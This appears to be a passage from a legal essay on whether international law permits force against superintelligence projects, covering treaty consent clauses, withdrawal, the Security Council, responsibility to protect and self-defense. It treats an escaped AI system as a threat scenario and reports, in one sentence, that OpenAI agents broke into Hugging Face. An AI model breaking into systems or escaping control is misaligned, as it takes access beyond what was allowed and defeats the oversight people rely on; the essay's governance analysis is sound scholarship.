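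Butchard's *Territorial Integrity, Political Independence, and Consent* starts from the question underlying this disagreement, which is how a rule that permits no derogation can have recognized exceptions. Buchan and Tsagourias answer that the rule never covered consensual force, so a treaty permitting such force does not derogate from it. They also deny that the whole ban on force is peremptory. Finally, they point out that the Security Council's own power to use force comes from a treaty, so a principle that states can't authorize force by treaty would rule out that power too.

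This is a good answer to anyone who thinks advance consent is always worthless. It is less convincing against Gaja, who objects to how much the state has given away. A government that has let every other member decide when to bomb it has very little control over what happens, less than one that invites troops in for a known purpose. Buchan and Tsagourias also rest part of their case on comparing ECOWAS to a constitutional order with its own organs, shared principles and rules for making decisions. That part doesn't apply to Article XII, under which no organ makes the decision.

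If Article XII did conflict with a peremptory norm, the whole treaty would be void, including its provisions on chip monitoring and inspections, because Article 44 of the Vienna Convention does not allow the offending clause to be severed from the rest. States almost never invoke this rule, and the members might go on treating the treaty as valid. But a member that regretted joining would have a respectable legal argument for leaving.

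The coalition's recruiting methods could also undermine its members' consent. A treaty obtained by an unlawful threat of force is void. Critics of the Cyprus settlement have complained of pressure, but according to a legal opinion published by the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, unequal bargaining power is not coercion. By that standard, the AI coalition could use sanctions and chip restrictions to recruit members without voiding the treaty. Its announced willingness to bomb projects in states outside the treaty is a greater legal risk, because a country that joined under that threat could later argue that its consent was void.

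Even valid consent wouldn't cover every strike. A government can't authorize a foreign air force to do what it could not lawfully do itself, and in peacetime it could hardly lawfully bomb a building with engineers inside when its police could close it. Article XII also requires attackers to limit civilian harm only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", but the law of war prohibits excessive civilian harm whatever the mission requires.

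Most members would seldom need to rely on advance consent. If a company in a member state were secretly building a superintelligence (Case B), the government could raid the site or invite help. Advance consent matters mainly when the government itself is cheating and objects to the strike, and lawyers disagree about its value in that situation. It would also matter if an escaped system (Case C) had cut a government's communications or paralyzed its ministries. There might be nobody who could give permission in time, and advance consent would then serve the purpose that treaties like the African ones were meant for, without overriding anyone's objection.

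### A state that has withdrawn

Article XV lets a member leave on twelve months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The wording comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires only 90 days' notice. During the year, the departing state must hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes further than the withdrawal terms they found in earlier treaties. After leaving, the state remains subject to Protective Actions if there is credible evidence that it is working toward superintelligence.

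A treaty can provide that obligations continue after a state withdraws. The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for twenty years after withdrawal, and companies continued to sue Italy under it after Italy left in 2016. Article XV's drafters could likewise have made a state's consent to strikes continue after its departure, but the article describes the departed state as "a non-Party" and leaves it exposed on that basis. A strike on it would therefore need the same justification as a strike on a country that never joined.

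Rewriting the clause to make consent irrevocable might not help, because even the strongest defenders of treaty consent treat it as revocable. Buchan and Tsagourias think that a state's consent lasts for the life of the organization "or until the state withdraws". They answer worries about sovereignty by saying that states exercise it when they accept limits on it, and that an unhappy member can leave. Irrevocable consent would rule out the second answer and be much more vulnerable to Gaja's objection.

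On this view, a state's consent to force would still apply during the notice period, so requiring a year's notice would be useful. But states don't always respect notice periods. In January 2024 Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso announced that they were leaving ECOWAS immediately, while ECOWAS insisted on a full year's notice. North Korea gave three months' notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, then suspended it one day before the period ended. In 2003 it revived the old notice and claimed that its withdrawal took effect the next day. An AI treaty would need a rule that a suspended notice starts again from the beginning. It would also need to account for a government that hides its chips before announcing its withdrawal.

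Scher and colleagues cite Security Council Resolution 1718 to support the idea that a state remains a target after leaving a treaty. The resolution imposed sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, but it didn't authorize force. The sanctions bound North Korea because it was a member of the United Nations, so its departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty made no difference. A state that left an AI treaty after breaking its promise to give up its chips would still be responsible for that breach. The other parties could respond with trade measures, but the breach would not entitle them to bomb it.

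### A state that never joined

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent. The third state must accept any obligation expressly and in writing. The United States has never ratified the Convention, but it accepts much of it as customary law, and this rule is among the least controversial. Two countries therefore can't use a treaty to give each other permission to bomb a third that hasn't consented.

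Article XII also has a drafting problem, because it allows strikes on non-members for activities "in violation of" the agreement, and a state can't violate an agreement it never joined. Under another article of the draft (an earlier form is Article I in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*), each member promises to "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures against development in non-member states. Applied to an airstrike, this promise would oblige members to assist or allow a breach of the Charter. Article 103 of the Charter puts Charter obligations above those in any other agreement, so a member could lawfully refuse to open its airspace to the bombers.

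Peremptory norms are also a much bigger problem here. The target has consented to nothing, so no one can argue that the force is consensual and therefore outside the ban. When the International Law Commission drafted the rule on void treaties in the 1960s, its first example was a treaty that contemplated an unlawful use of force. The United States and China could agree in Article XII not to regard such a strike as aggression, but that would bind only the members, and other governments could still call it aggression.

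The coalition would not gain authority to use force by presenting itself as a regional organization. Chapter VIII of the Charter lets such bodies deal with threats to peace, but Article 53 requires the Security Council to approve their enforcement actions. A coalition led from Washington and Beijing to police the whole world is also not regional in any ordinary sense, and the powers claimed in the African treaties extended only to their own members.

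Even without force, a coalition has a lot of lawful power over countries that stay out, though the draft's supporters might object that the treaty would be defenseless against them. In a post on the forum LessWrong, MIRI's governance team lists ways to put pressure on them, such as refusing to sell them chips and chip-making machines, banning imports of their AI services, and forbidding the coalition's own citizens to fund or assist banned research anywhere. States may generally do all of this without anyone's permission, subject to their trade agreements. Members would also get access to supervised computing power, and poorer countries would get help with costs.

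The team expects this to work because a few companies in a few countries make almost all advanced chips, and the chips an outsider already owns will wear out or become obsolete. If the team is right, a coalition that included the United States, China and the main chip-making countries would seldom face an outsider able to build a superintelligence, so it would lose little by giving up unilateral strikes. The argument is weaker if algorithms improve so fast that old chips are enough. The team acknowledges this risk but thinks it would take many years to develop, an estimate that looks optimistic given AI's recent contributions to AI research.

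### How arms control treaties handle violations

The main treaties on weapons of mass destruction leave decisions about force to the Security Council. Under Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, members can suspend a violator's rights or recommend collective measures that conform to international law. In especially grave cases, they must refer the matter to the General Assembly and the Security Council. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no enforcement clause and relies on inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency's statute requires its board to report violations to the Council, as the board did with Iran in 2006.

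Syria is the best test of whether states read an implied right of force into such treaties. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and investigators later found that its forces had used chemical weapons again. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed sites they linked to the program. Britain's published legal case rested on humanitarian need, and the convention had no clause that the three could cite as permission. If a treaty with 193 members, inspectors and a proven violation did not permit force, a court is unlikely to find permission implied in an AI treaty. This is presumably why Scher and colleagues wrote permission into their proposed agreement. They say that other agreements leave the threat of force implicit, and that they made it explicit because deterrence is central to the plan and clear terms make misuse less likely.

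Both reasons are sensible, but they support a clause that limits force without authorizing it. Members could promise that if any of them used force against an AI project, relying on whatever right it had under the Charter, it would publish its evidence, attack nothing else and stop when the danger ended. MIRI presents the agreement as a way to avert attacks that frightened states might otherwise make, and this clause would serve that aim without purporting to create a new right to use force.

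### A lawful version and its cost in speed

Article XII would need several changes to be lawful. Against states that never joined or have left, it would have to permit force only with the Security Council's authorization, while keeping the economic measures. Its general duty toward outsiders could follow the Antarctic Treaty, whose members promise to make appropriate efforts, "consistent with the Charter of the United Nations", to see that nobody breaks the treaty's principles in Antarctica. The reference to self-defense would become a statement that the agreement doesn't affect existing rights under Article 51 of the Charter.

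Members' consent would have to be much narrower. It could cover only listed facilities and limited methods, such as cutting power or disabling chips, and take effect only after a vote by a body that excluded both accuser and accused. The drafters could also put this consent in an optional protocol, so that the main treaty would survive if the protocol were void. This would satisfy Buchan and Tsagourias and answer most of Gaja's concerns, but De Wet would still require the target's agreement at the time force was used.

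Relying on the Security Council to authorize force would cause delay. The Council took almost four months to authorize force after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and about a month after Libya's uprising began in 2011. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, their unit of computing power, would need two years to reach the prohibited level of training. By the same arithmetic, 10,000 of them would need about 28 hours, less than the 36 hours an accused state has just to acknowledge a complaint.

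But that level is deliberately low, and reaching it doesn't produce a superintelligence. A training run a thousand times larger would take about three years on 10,000 such chips, or nearly four months on 100,000. According to Scher and colleagues, a data center with 100,000 chips is hard to hide. If the coalition noticed the run early, it would have time for inspections, a vote and an appeal to the Council. But if better methods cut the computing needed by a factor of ten, the run on 100,000 chips would take under two weeks, and a Council moving at its usual pace would act too late. So the risk of waiting for the Council depends mostly on how fast AI research moves, which the treaty is meant to slow.

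Treaty members could have faster tools than bombing. Scher and colleagues suggest that American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's chip clusters that would let either side shut them off permanently. Alternatively, new chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working, so a state that left the treaty would lose the use of them. A government that accepts such controls agrees to a specific measure in advance, and enforcing it doesn't require flying over that government's territory. These devices don't yet exist in a form that would resist a determined government, and the team thinks good ones are two to five years away. They would also be dangerous, since a rival or a hacker could switch off a country's AI services during a crisis.

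No such device would reach a state that stayed outside the treaty and made its own chips. If a permanent member of the Security Council also protected that state, a lawful version of Article XII would not allow force against it.

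## The Security Council and the responsibility to protect

The UN Security Council can authorize force against any country, including one that never joined an AI treaty. Article 25 of the UN Charter commits every member to carry out the Council's decisions. A strike that the Council authorized would not require a prior armed attack or the target's consent, so few lawyers would dispute a state's right to carry it out. MIRI's draft treaty mentions appealing to the Council only as one of the measures treaty members should try before acting on their own.

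### How the Council authorizes force

Under Article 39, the Council decides whether there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". If it finds one, it can order measures short of force under Article 41, such as a trade embargo. Article 42 allows force if the Council considers that such measures "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate", so it can skip sanctions that it expects to fail. The Charter calls for governments to agree to place troops at the Council's disposal, but no government has ever signed such an agreement. The Council instead authorizes willing states to act. In 1990, it let Kuwait's allies use "all necessary means" to expel Iraq.

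Since a threat to the peace need not involve an attack, the Council can skip the questions of attribution and imminence that make self-defense hard to apply to AI. It can also authorize preventive force. In 2004 a panel advising Secretary-General Kofi Annan concluded that governments with good arguments and evidence for preventive action should take them to the Council instead of striking first on their own.

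The Charter sets no minimum probability either. If nine members voted to treat a 1% chance of extinction as a threat to the peace, and no permanent member vetoed the decision, it would legally be one. In 1995 the appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that the Council must stay within the Charter's purposes and principles. But it also called a threat to the peace "more of a political concept", and no international court has overturned a Council finding that one exists.

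The main safeguard in seeking Council authorization is that a government has to persuade others. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented intelligence about Iraqi weapons to the Council. Most members remained unconvinced, and the intelligence turned out to be wrong. A government that misjudged what a data center was doing would face the same skepticism if it went to the Council, but not if it claimed self-defense and struck first.

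### Weapons proliferation and Ebola as threats

In *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, the UN Security Council affirmed that the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons "constitutes a threat to international peace and security". The Council was not responding to any particular attack. As Chatham House explains, this finding allowed it to act under Chapter VII, and so to bind every state. The resolution requires all governments to prohibit private groups from making or acquiring such weapons, and to enforce the ban.

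A similar resolution could order every government to prohibit companies from building superintelligence, track large chip clusters, and report to a committee. It would bind every country without ratification. In Case B, where a government allows a reckless company's work, this would be a far better remedy than bombing.

The weapons resolution would need one change, however. It defines a non-state actor as one "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", so a company with a government license would escape the ban. Without that phrase, the resolution would restrict governments as well as companies. The permanent members could easily accept the 2004 version because they kept their own nuclear weapons. Acheson's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* records South Africa's complaint that the world would remain under threat as long as anyone had such weapons. Countries without advanced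 AI could make a similar complaint about a ban that exempted American and Chinese laboratories.

Resolution 1540 didn't authorize force, and Britain, one of its sponsors, assured other governments that any enforcement action would require a new decision. Acheson reports that Indonesia was still uneasy about the Council acting as a legislature, and that Cuba feared the "deliberately ambiguous provisions" might allow actions that undermined the Charter. Only a year earlier, the United States and Britain had invaded Iraq, relying on older resolutions that didn't explicitly authorize an invasion. An AI resolution would have to state clearly whether it permitted force, or a frightened government might later claim that it did.

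The Council has also made a lawful activity unlawful for one country. In 2006 it ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't forbid, and imposed sanctions under Article 41, which excludes force. The Council could likewise order a government to halt a particular training run. But Iran kept enriching for years, so such an order might not stop a determined government in time.

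In September 2014, the UN Security Council (2014) extended the idea of a threat to include a disease when it determined in Resolution 2177 that the "unprecedented extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa" threatened international peace and security. It reasoned that Ebola could undo years of peacebuilding in Liberia, Guinea and Sierra Leone and, unless contained, lead to civil unrest. The Global Observatory reported that more than 6,000 people had died by early December and suggested that the Council was continuing to broaden what counts as a threat.

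The Ebola virus has no intentions, and no government had released it, so the precedent suits an escaped AI system that is killing people (Case C), where it may be unclear which state is responsible or whether the machine has attacked anyone. But the Council didn't invoke Chapter VII over Ebola. It asked governments to lift travel restrictions and send medical staff, and the affected countries wanted the help. Nothing in the episode suggests that the Council would use force against a country that had failed to contain a disease.

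The Security Council's members do not always agree to widen the concept of a threat to the peace. In December 2021 Russia vetoed a draft resolution that treated climate change as a factor in conflicts, although twelve members had voted for it. In 2020 the Council took more than three months to pass its first resolution on COVID-19, largely because the United States and China disagreed over whether to mention the World Health Organization.

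### The veto

A permanent member can veto even a resolution directed against itself. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but only when the Council is seeking a peaceful settlement. The Council therefore can't authorize a strike on the United States or China, where a superintelligence is most likely to be built.

The veto may also protect allies of the permanent members. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the UN Security Council Do?* lists the wars in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine as cases of Council paralysis. In Yudkowsky's examples, Russia would veto a strike on itself, and either Russia or China could veto a strike on North Korea.

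The governments that wrote the UN Charter deliberately let the great powers veto the use of force against themselves, because a UN war with one of them would mean another world war. The same concern arises when the target is a data center in a country with nuclear weapons, so the veto is more than a technicality, though a supporter of strikes might still find it absurd that the rule exempts the most dangerous projects.

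The veto matters less if the United States and China agree. Both voted for sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, and they could probably get the Council to act against a country that no other permanent member protects. Yudkowsky's plan assumes that the two would cooperate. If they did, a coalition would have little excuse for bypassing the Council, unless the target was Russia, Britain or France, or a country that one of them protects.

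### What governments have said about AI

Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. The *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) from Security Council Report, an organization that follows the Council's work, describes disagreement among members about whether the Council had any role in AI. Some thought it had to keep up with new technology to prevent threats. Others preferred the General Assembly and specialized forums, and Russia in particular worried that the Council would pre-empt talks under way elsewhere.

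At a Security Council debate on September 24, 2025, the American representative rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. According to the UN's summary, *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*, he also described "so-called 'existential risks'" as one of several ideological fixations that endangered progress. A government with that view is unlikely to vote that AI threatens the peace. China asked for consensus on global governance. The Greek prime minister urged the Council to govern AI as it had once dealt with nuclear weapons, and Poland's president wanted it to enforce limits on AI in armed conflict. The summary contains no proposal to use force against AI development.

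Three months later, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and security. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* notes that the four committed to following the subject but took no position on how to govern AI, because UN members disagree about whether the Council should be involved at all.

On September 23, 2026, the Council held its first meeting on the safety of increasingly capable AI, including the risk that humans lose control of it. France convened the meeting after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the ambassadors that the dangers were "real and imminent".

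Lawyers use "imminent" as a condition for self-defense, but Bengio wasn't making a legal claim. He asked for a shared definition of AI incidents, a way to report them, and international agreements on making AI safe by design. The company executives made similar requests, according to *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. Sam Altman wanted common standards for measuring what AI systems can do. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to verify each other's commitments. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face warned against letting fear and science-fiction imagery drive decisions.

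*安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026) reports that all five permanent members spoke. France wanted common rules within the UN framework. Britain emphasized safety and transparency from companies, and China called for solidarity and equal attention to development and security. Russia said that states should decide on controls nationally. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause, and that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a review of the week by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, quotes that remark.

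These positions leave an Article 39 finding on AI a long way off, though France and others have started to argue that AI falls within the Council's responsibilities. France's argument was that AI makes dangerous knowledge easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. Liberia's ambassador said more bluntly that any technology affecting war, sovereignty and stability was "squarely within the purview of the Council", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). But the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* calls the implications of AI for Article 39 "underdeveloped" and argues that the permanent members don't agree enough even to create a new committee on AI.

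AI is also widely discussed outside the Council. At the General Assembly's opening debate in 2026, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned it, compared with five delegations four years earlier, and the United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents. On November 24, Secretary-General António Guterres called for common baselines for the most advanced systems and "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The accounts of these meetings mention no government that proposed force to stop AI development. Some governments may have considered it, since ministries rarely discuss military options in public, but an advocate of strikes can't yet cite any state's declared policy for support.

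Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) warns that a new technology's dangers may become fully visible only after it is widely deployed, when the dangers are harder to contain. This is a milder version of the argument for acting before a superintelligence exists. In response, the report makes the modest recommendation that an informal group of experts advise the Council.

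### What the General Assembly can do

When a veto blocks the Council, governments can turn to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In November 1950, during the Korean War, the Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution. In it, the Assembly claimed the power to recommend collective measures, including armed force, when disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting.

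The General Assembly's Uniting for Peace resolution is of little use for justifying attacks on AI projects. It provides for armed force only in response to a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and a training run would be at most a threat to the peace. An Assembly recommendation also doesn't suspend the Charter's ban on force. Most lawyers think the Assembly can encourage states to use a right they already have, such as collective self-defense, but can't give them a new one. In a 1962 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice reserved coercive action for the Security Council.

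The Assembly can still act without force. It can recommend sanctions and ask the International Court of Justice whether governments have a duty to stop reckless AI development. It has set up the 40-member scientific panel, which could give governments a shared assessment of the danger. Since 2022 it has also met to debate every veto, so a permanent member that protected a dangerous project would be called on to explain itself. That might not change the member's position. Russia did not withdraw from Ukraine after 141 countries voted in March 2022 to demand it.

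### The responsibility to protect

Advocates of force might appeal to the responsibility to protect, since it arose from cases in which governments let people die while outsiders debated whether they could intervene. After the genocide in Rwanda and the war in Kosovo, Canada set up the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty, which reported in December 2001. The commission argued that sovereignty includes a duty to protect one's own people, and that when a state is unwilling or unable to do so, an international responsibility to protect them overrides the principle of non-intervention.

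The commission reserved military intervention for large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing, either under way or likely. The deaths could result from deliberate action, neglect or a state's collapse. The interveners must mainly intend to stop the suffering, have good reason to believe that milder measures would fail, and use no more force than they need. They must also have a reasonable chance of success, and acting must not be likely to have worse consequences than doing nothing. The commission considered the Security Council the right body to authorize action but warned that if the Council failed to act, others might do so without it.

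These criteria come close to covering the AI case. The government in Case B would count as neglectful, and the commission accepted action before the killing started if there was clear evidence that it was likely. It also included overwhelming natural or environmental catastrophes that put many lives at risk and that a state can't or won't cope with. A disaster caused by an escaped machine (Case C) would fit that category fairly well, even if nobody had committed a crime.

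But the commission concluded that military action against any of the five permanent members would probably fail the test of consequences, even if every other condition were met, because a major war would be hard to avoid. It extended this reasoning to other major powers. It acknowledged the double standard but argued that being unable to intervene everywhere is no reason not to intervene anywhere. This is a reasonable answer when a massacre in one country doesn't affect the chance of stopping one in another. It works less well for superintelligence, because the targets that matter most are in the major powers and, if the extinction argument is right, one project left alone there could kill everyone.

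Governments accepted a much narrower version at the 2005 World Summit. In paragraph 138, quoted in the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *2005 World Summit Outcome A/60/L.1* (2005), each state accepts a responsibility to protect "its populations from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity". In paragraph 139, governments say they are prepared to take collective action through the Security Council, case by case, if peaceful means are inadequate and a state is "manifestly failing" to protect its people from those crimes. This version drops natural catastrophes and the criteria for using force.

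The 2005 commitment gave states no new right to use force, and it didn't revive the right governments had claimed to invade for the sake of a foreign population. The United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect* notes that the 2004 and 2005 reports leading up to the summit relied on the Council's existing powers under Chapter VII as a last resort. Sulyok (2014), in *Interpretative Challenges in the 2005 World Summit Outcome*, traces the responsibility to protect to an effort to recast the old debate over humanitarian intervention.

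### Cyclone Nargis

In 2008 France tried to extend the commitment to a natural disaster. Cyclone Nargis struck Burma on May 2, and about 138,000 people died or went missing. The military government kept out most foreign aid workers while French and American ships carrying supplies waited offshore. Bernard Kouchner, the French foreign minister, proposed that the Council invoke the responsibility to protect and authorize aid deliveries whether or not the generals agreed.

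China, Russia and several other members opposed the idea. Even governments appalled by the generals' conduct doubted that the 2005 text covered a cyclone. Gareth Evans, who had co-chaired the 2001 commission, argued that the text could apply if the generals' obstruction was bad enough to be a crime against humanity. The Council never acted. In late May Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon persuaded the junta's leader to admit aid workers, and Burma's neighbors helped organize the relief.

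The following year Ban warned against applying the principle to climate change, AIDS or natural disasters, because this would "stretch the concept beyond recognition or operational utility". Extending it to AI would stretch it further. In Burma people were already dying, everyone could see the disaster, and the proposal was to deliver food and medicine. If governments wouldn't accept the extension then, they are unlikely to accept it for blowing up a data center in another country to prevent a disaster that may never happen. Some of the reluctance over Burma was practical, though, because aid agencies feared that an uninvited delivery would provoke the generals into shutting them out altogether.

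Evans's argument doesn't justify strikes either. A crime against humanity requires a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and a government that lets a company take terrible risks isn't carrying out such an attack. In Case A, a state that used its superintelligence to exterminate a rival's population would commit one of the four crimes, but by then the rival could defend itself under Article 51.

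### Whose population is at risk

The responsibility to protect also fits this threat poorly because it is meant to rescue a population from its own government, whereas superintelligence mostly endangers people outside the country developing it. If an American company caused human extinction, about 96% of the dead would be outside the United States. For a Chinese company, the figure would be about 82%.

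An advocate could reply that the government would also be failing to protect its own citizens, which is all the principle requires. But outsiders would then be claiming to bomb a country for the sake of its own people when they mainly feared for their own lives, an oddity that also arises with collective self-defense. The Charter already treats dangers that cross borders as threats to the peace. Since the Council must authorize force either way, calling the problem a failure to protect adds nothing legally and makes the argument harder to believe.

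The principle may be more useful as a model for a new commitment. Governments could accept a duty to control dangerous AI within their borders, help each other with testing and inspection, and agree to respond together through the Council if a state manifestly failed in that duty. They would need to negotiate a new text, because the 2005 one covers only the four crimes. Even with the memory of Rwanda and Srebrenica, governments took four years to get from the commission's report to the summit, and the result left every veto in place.

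### Libya and the backlash

The Council has used the principle to support a war against a government only once. In February 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's forces fired on protesters in Libya, and an armed uprising followed. On March 17, with his troops approaching the rebel city of Benghazi, the Council adopted Resolution 1973. It authorized "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but ruled out a foreign occupation. Ten members voted in favor, and Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained.

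NATO aircraft stopped the advance on Benghazi, but the campaign continued for seven months, until rebels had overthrown and killed Gaddafi. Russia and China accused NATO of using its permission to protect civilians to change the government. NATO's defenders answered that civilians couldn't be safe while he remained in power. Brazil proposed that the Council monitor future interventions more closely. From October 2011 onward, Russia and China vetoed a series of resolutions on Syria, including some that didn't threaten force. They had other reasons to protect Syria's government, but after Libya they also had a respectable argument for their vetoes.

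A resolution authorizing force against a data center would have to overcome this history. It could name the facility, forbid attacks on anything else and expire after a few weeks, unlike Resolution 1973, which had no end date. Even so, an air campaign that began with radar sites could easily grow, and Russia and China would suspect that this was the intention.

The 2011 intervention in Libya may also make countries less willing to disarm. Gaddafi gave up his nuclear and chemical weapons programs in 2003 in return for better relations with the West. In 2011 North Korea's foreign ministry said that this bargain had been a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. A government asked to surrender its AI chips and admit inspectors could draw the same conclusion.

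### Illegal but legitimate

If the Council refused to act, advocates of force could still cite the "illegal but legitimate" verdict on NATO's 1999 war over Kosovo. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop its forces' attacks on ethnic Albanians in the province. Russia would have vetoed any authorization, so NATO never asked for one. The verdict came from an independent commission set up on the initiative of Sweden's prime minister. It considered the war legitimate because governments had exhausted diplomacy and the war freed most of Kosovo's population from a long period of oppression.

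Several facts supported NATO's case for bombing Yugoslavia. In September 1998 the Council had found that the situation in Kosovo threatened peace in the region. Two days after the bombing began, Russia proposed a resolution demanding that it stop, which the Council rejected by twelve votes to three. All nineteen NATO members had agreed to the campaign. Journalists had reported massacres, and after the war hundreds of thousands of refugees went home. In June 1999 the Council authorized an international force to keep the peace, which many people took as partial acceptance of the result.

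The verdict was still controversial, and in April 2000 the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, rejected any right of humanitarian intervention. The bombing also failed to prevent much of the harm it was meant to stop, since Yugoslav forces expelled most of the refugees after it started. A government facing strikes on its AI program might likewise speed up whatever the attackers feared.

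For the Council or anyone else to judge a strike on a data center this way, its supporters would need a similar record. They would have to bring their evidence to the Council and show that most members shared their fears, ideally by winning a finding that the project threatened the peace, or by losing the vote only to a single veto. The UN's scientific panel could assess the evidence beforehand, and its assessment would be more credible than one from the attackers' own intelligence agencies. The coalition would have to include countries that weren't natural allies and limit the attack to the project itself. As with self-defense, it would need to have halted its own projects and offered inspections first.

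Even then, a training run can't provide the kind of evidence that Kosovo did. People could see who was suffering before the war and check afterward whether the victims were better off. Only Case C would supply comparable evidence, because the escaped system would already be killing people. The comparison also fails if the target is a great power. Yugoslavia had no nuclear weapons, and Russia, which did, chose not to fight for it.

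## How self-defense law changed after September 11, and whether AI could change it again

Existing law offers very little support for strikes on AI projects, except with the Security Council's approval or perhaps once an escaped system is killing people. Advocates of such strikes can still hope the law will change. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, governments widened the right of self-defense within weeks, without amending the UN Charter. A year later the United States tried to widen it much further, but most other countries rejected the change.

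### How a breach can become a rule

Customary law develops through what states do and how other states respond, not through a legislature. A state does something that the accepted rules forbid or don't clearly allow, and gives a legal reason for it. Other governments accept the reason, protest or stay silent. If enough of them accept it and later act on it themselves, the exception becomes part of the law. If most protest, the act remains a breach. Because the Charter is a treaty, lawyers often describe this as a change in how its members interpret Article 51, but they look for much the same evidence.

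Whether a use of force changes customary law depends as much on the legal reason a state gives as on the act itself. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice accepted that a state's reliance on a new right might change custom if other states shared its view. But the Court found that the United States had claimed no new right. American officials had given political reasons for intervening, while their legal argument was ordinary collective self-defense. The Court added that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by appealing to a recognized exception, even if the exception doesn't fit. So a government that bombed a data center and called it ordinary self-defense would do little to create a right to bomb data centers. It would have to claim that right openly, for other states as well as itself. As Tom Dannenbaum and Rebecca Hamilton write in Just Security's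 *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026), a state that breaks a customary rule to create a new one is proposing a rule for all states.

Silence is harder to interpret than protest. In a 2008 dispute between Malaysia and Singapore, the International Court of Justice held that silence "may also speak", but only if the other state's conduct calls for a response. Sedehi (2026), in *Active, Articulated Silence*, applies this to the European Union, which issued more than ten statements on the 2026 war in Iran without mentioning the American and Israeli attack that began it. Sedehi argues that this selective silence implies that the attack was lawful, but not that the law on force has changed. The inference is doubtful, because fear of offending the United States explains the omission at least as well.

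The ban on force is also harder to change than most customary law. If its core is a peremptory norm, only a new norm of the same rank, accepted by the international community of states as a whole, can modify it. Lawyers who want a wider right of self-defense reply that they are only interpreting an exception the Charter already contains, but a few powerful governments can't reinterpret the Charter for all 193 members.

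### Self-defense against armed groups

Before September 2001, according to Ken Watkin in Just Security's *Operation Epic Fury*, many lawyers held that a state could defend itself against an armed group abroad only if the group's attack could be attributed to a state. On September 11, al-Qaeda killed almost 3,000 people in the United States. The next day, *Security Council Resolution 1368* (2001) condemned the attacks as a threat to international peace and recognized "the inherent right of individual or collective self-defence". *Security Council Resolution 1373* (2001) reaffirmed that right on September 28 and ordered every country to cut off terrorists' money and deny them shelter.

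Neither resolution named an attacker or authorized force. But the Council referred to self-defense before anyone had shown that a government was behind the attacks. NATO invoked its mutual-defense clause for the first time, and when American and British forces attacked Afghanistan on October 7, few governments objected. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese, who was uneasy about the change, observed that within days practically all states were treating an attack by a terrorist organization like aggression by a state.

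Lawyers can still read the Afghan precedent narrowly, to mean that states accepted force against a group only because its host was complicit. The Taliban, who ruled most of the country, had sheltered al-Qaeda and ignored the Council's demand, first made in 1999, that they hand over Osama bin Laden. The International Court of Justice left the question open in 2005. Watkin prefers the broader reading and quotes the legal scholar David Kretzmer, who wrote in 2013 that the requirement of attribution to a state "is no longer the majority view". He also cites three sets of principles that experts drew up between 2005 and 2024, the latest of which he helped write. These texts are better evidence of what their drafters think than of what governments accept. But the broader reading is probably right, because so many governments have fought armed groups abroad and claimed self-defense.

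Self-defense law still required an armed attack after September 11. In October 2001 the United States did not need to argue that an attack was coming, because one had already happened.

### States that are "unwilling or unable"

Defending against a group usually means bombing the country it operates from. Under the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, a victim state may do this without that country's consent if its government won't or can't stop the group. Terranova, in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, finds the argument, explicit or implied, in Israel's attacks on Palestinian fighters in Lebanon in 1981, Turkey's operations in northern Iraq in 1996, and the American raid that killed bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011. South Africa's apartheid government had used the argument in April 1980 to justify attacks on Namibian independence fighters in Zambia, and the Security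 Council condemned the attacks the next day.

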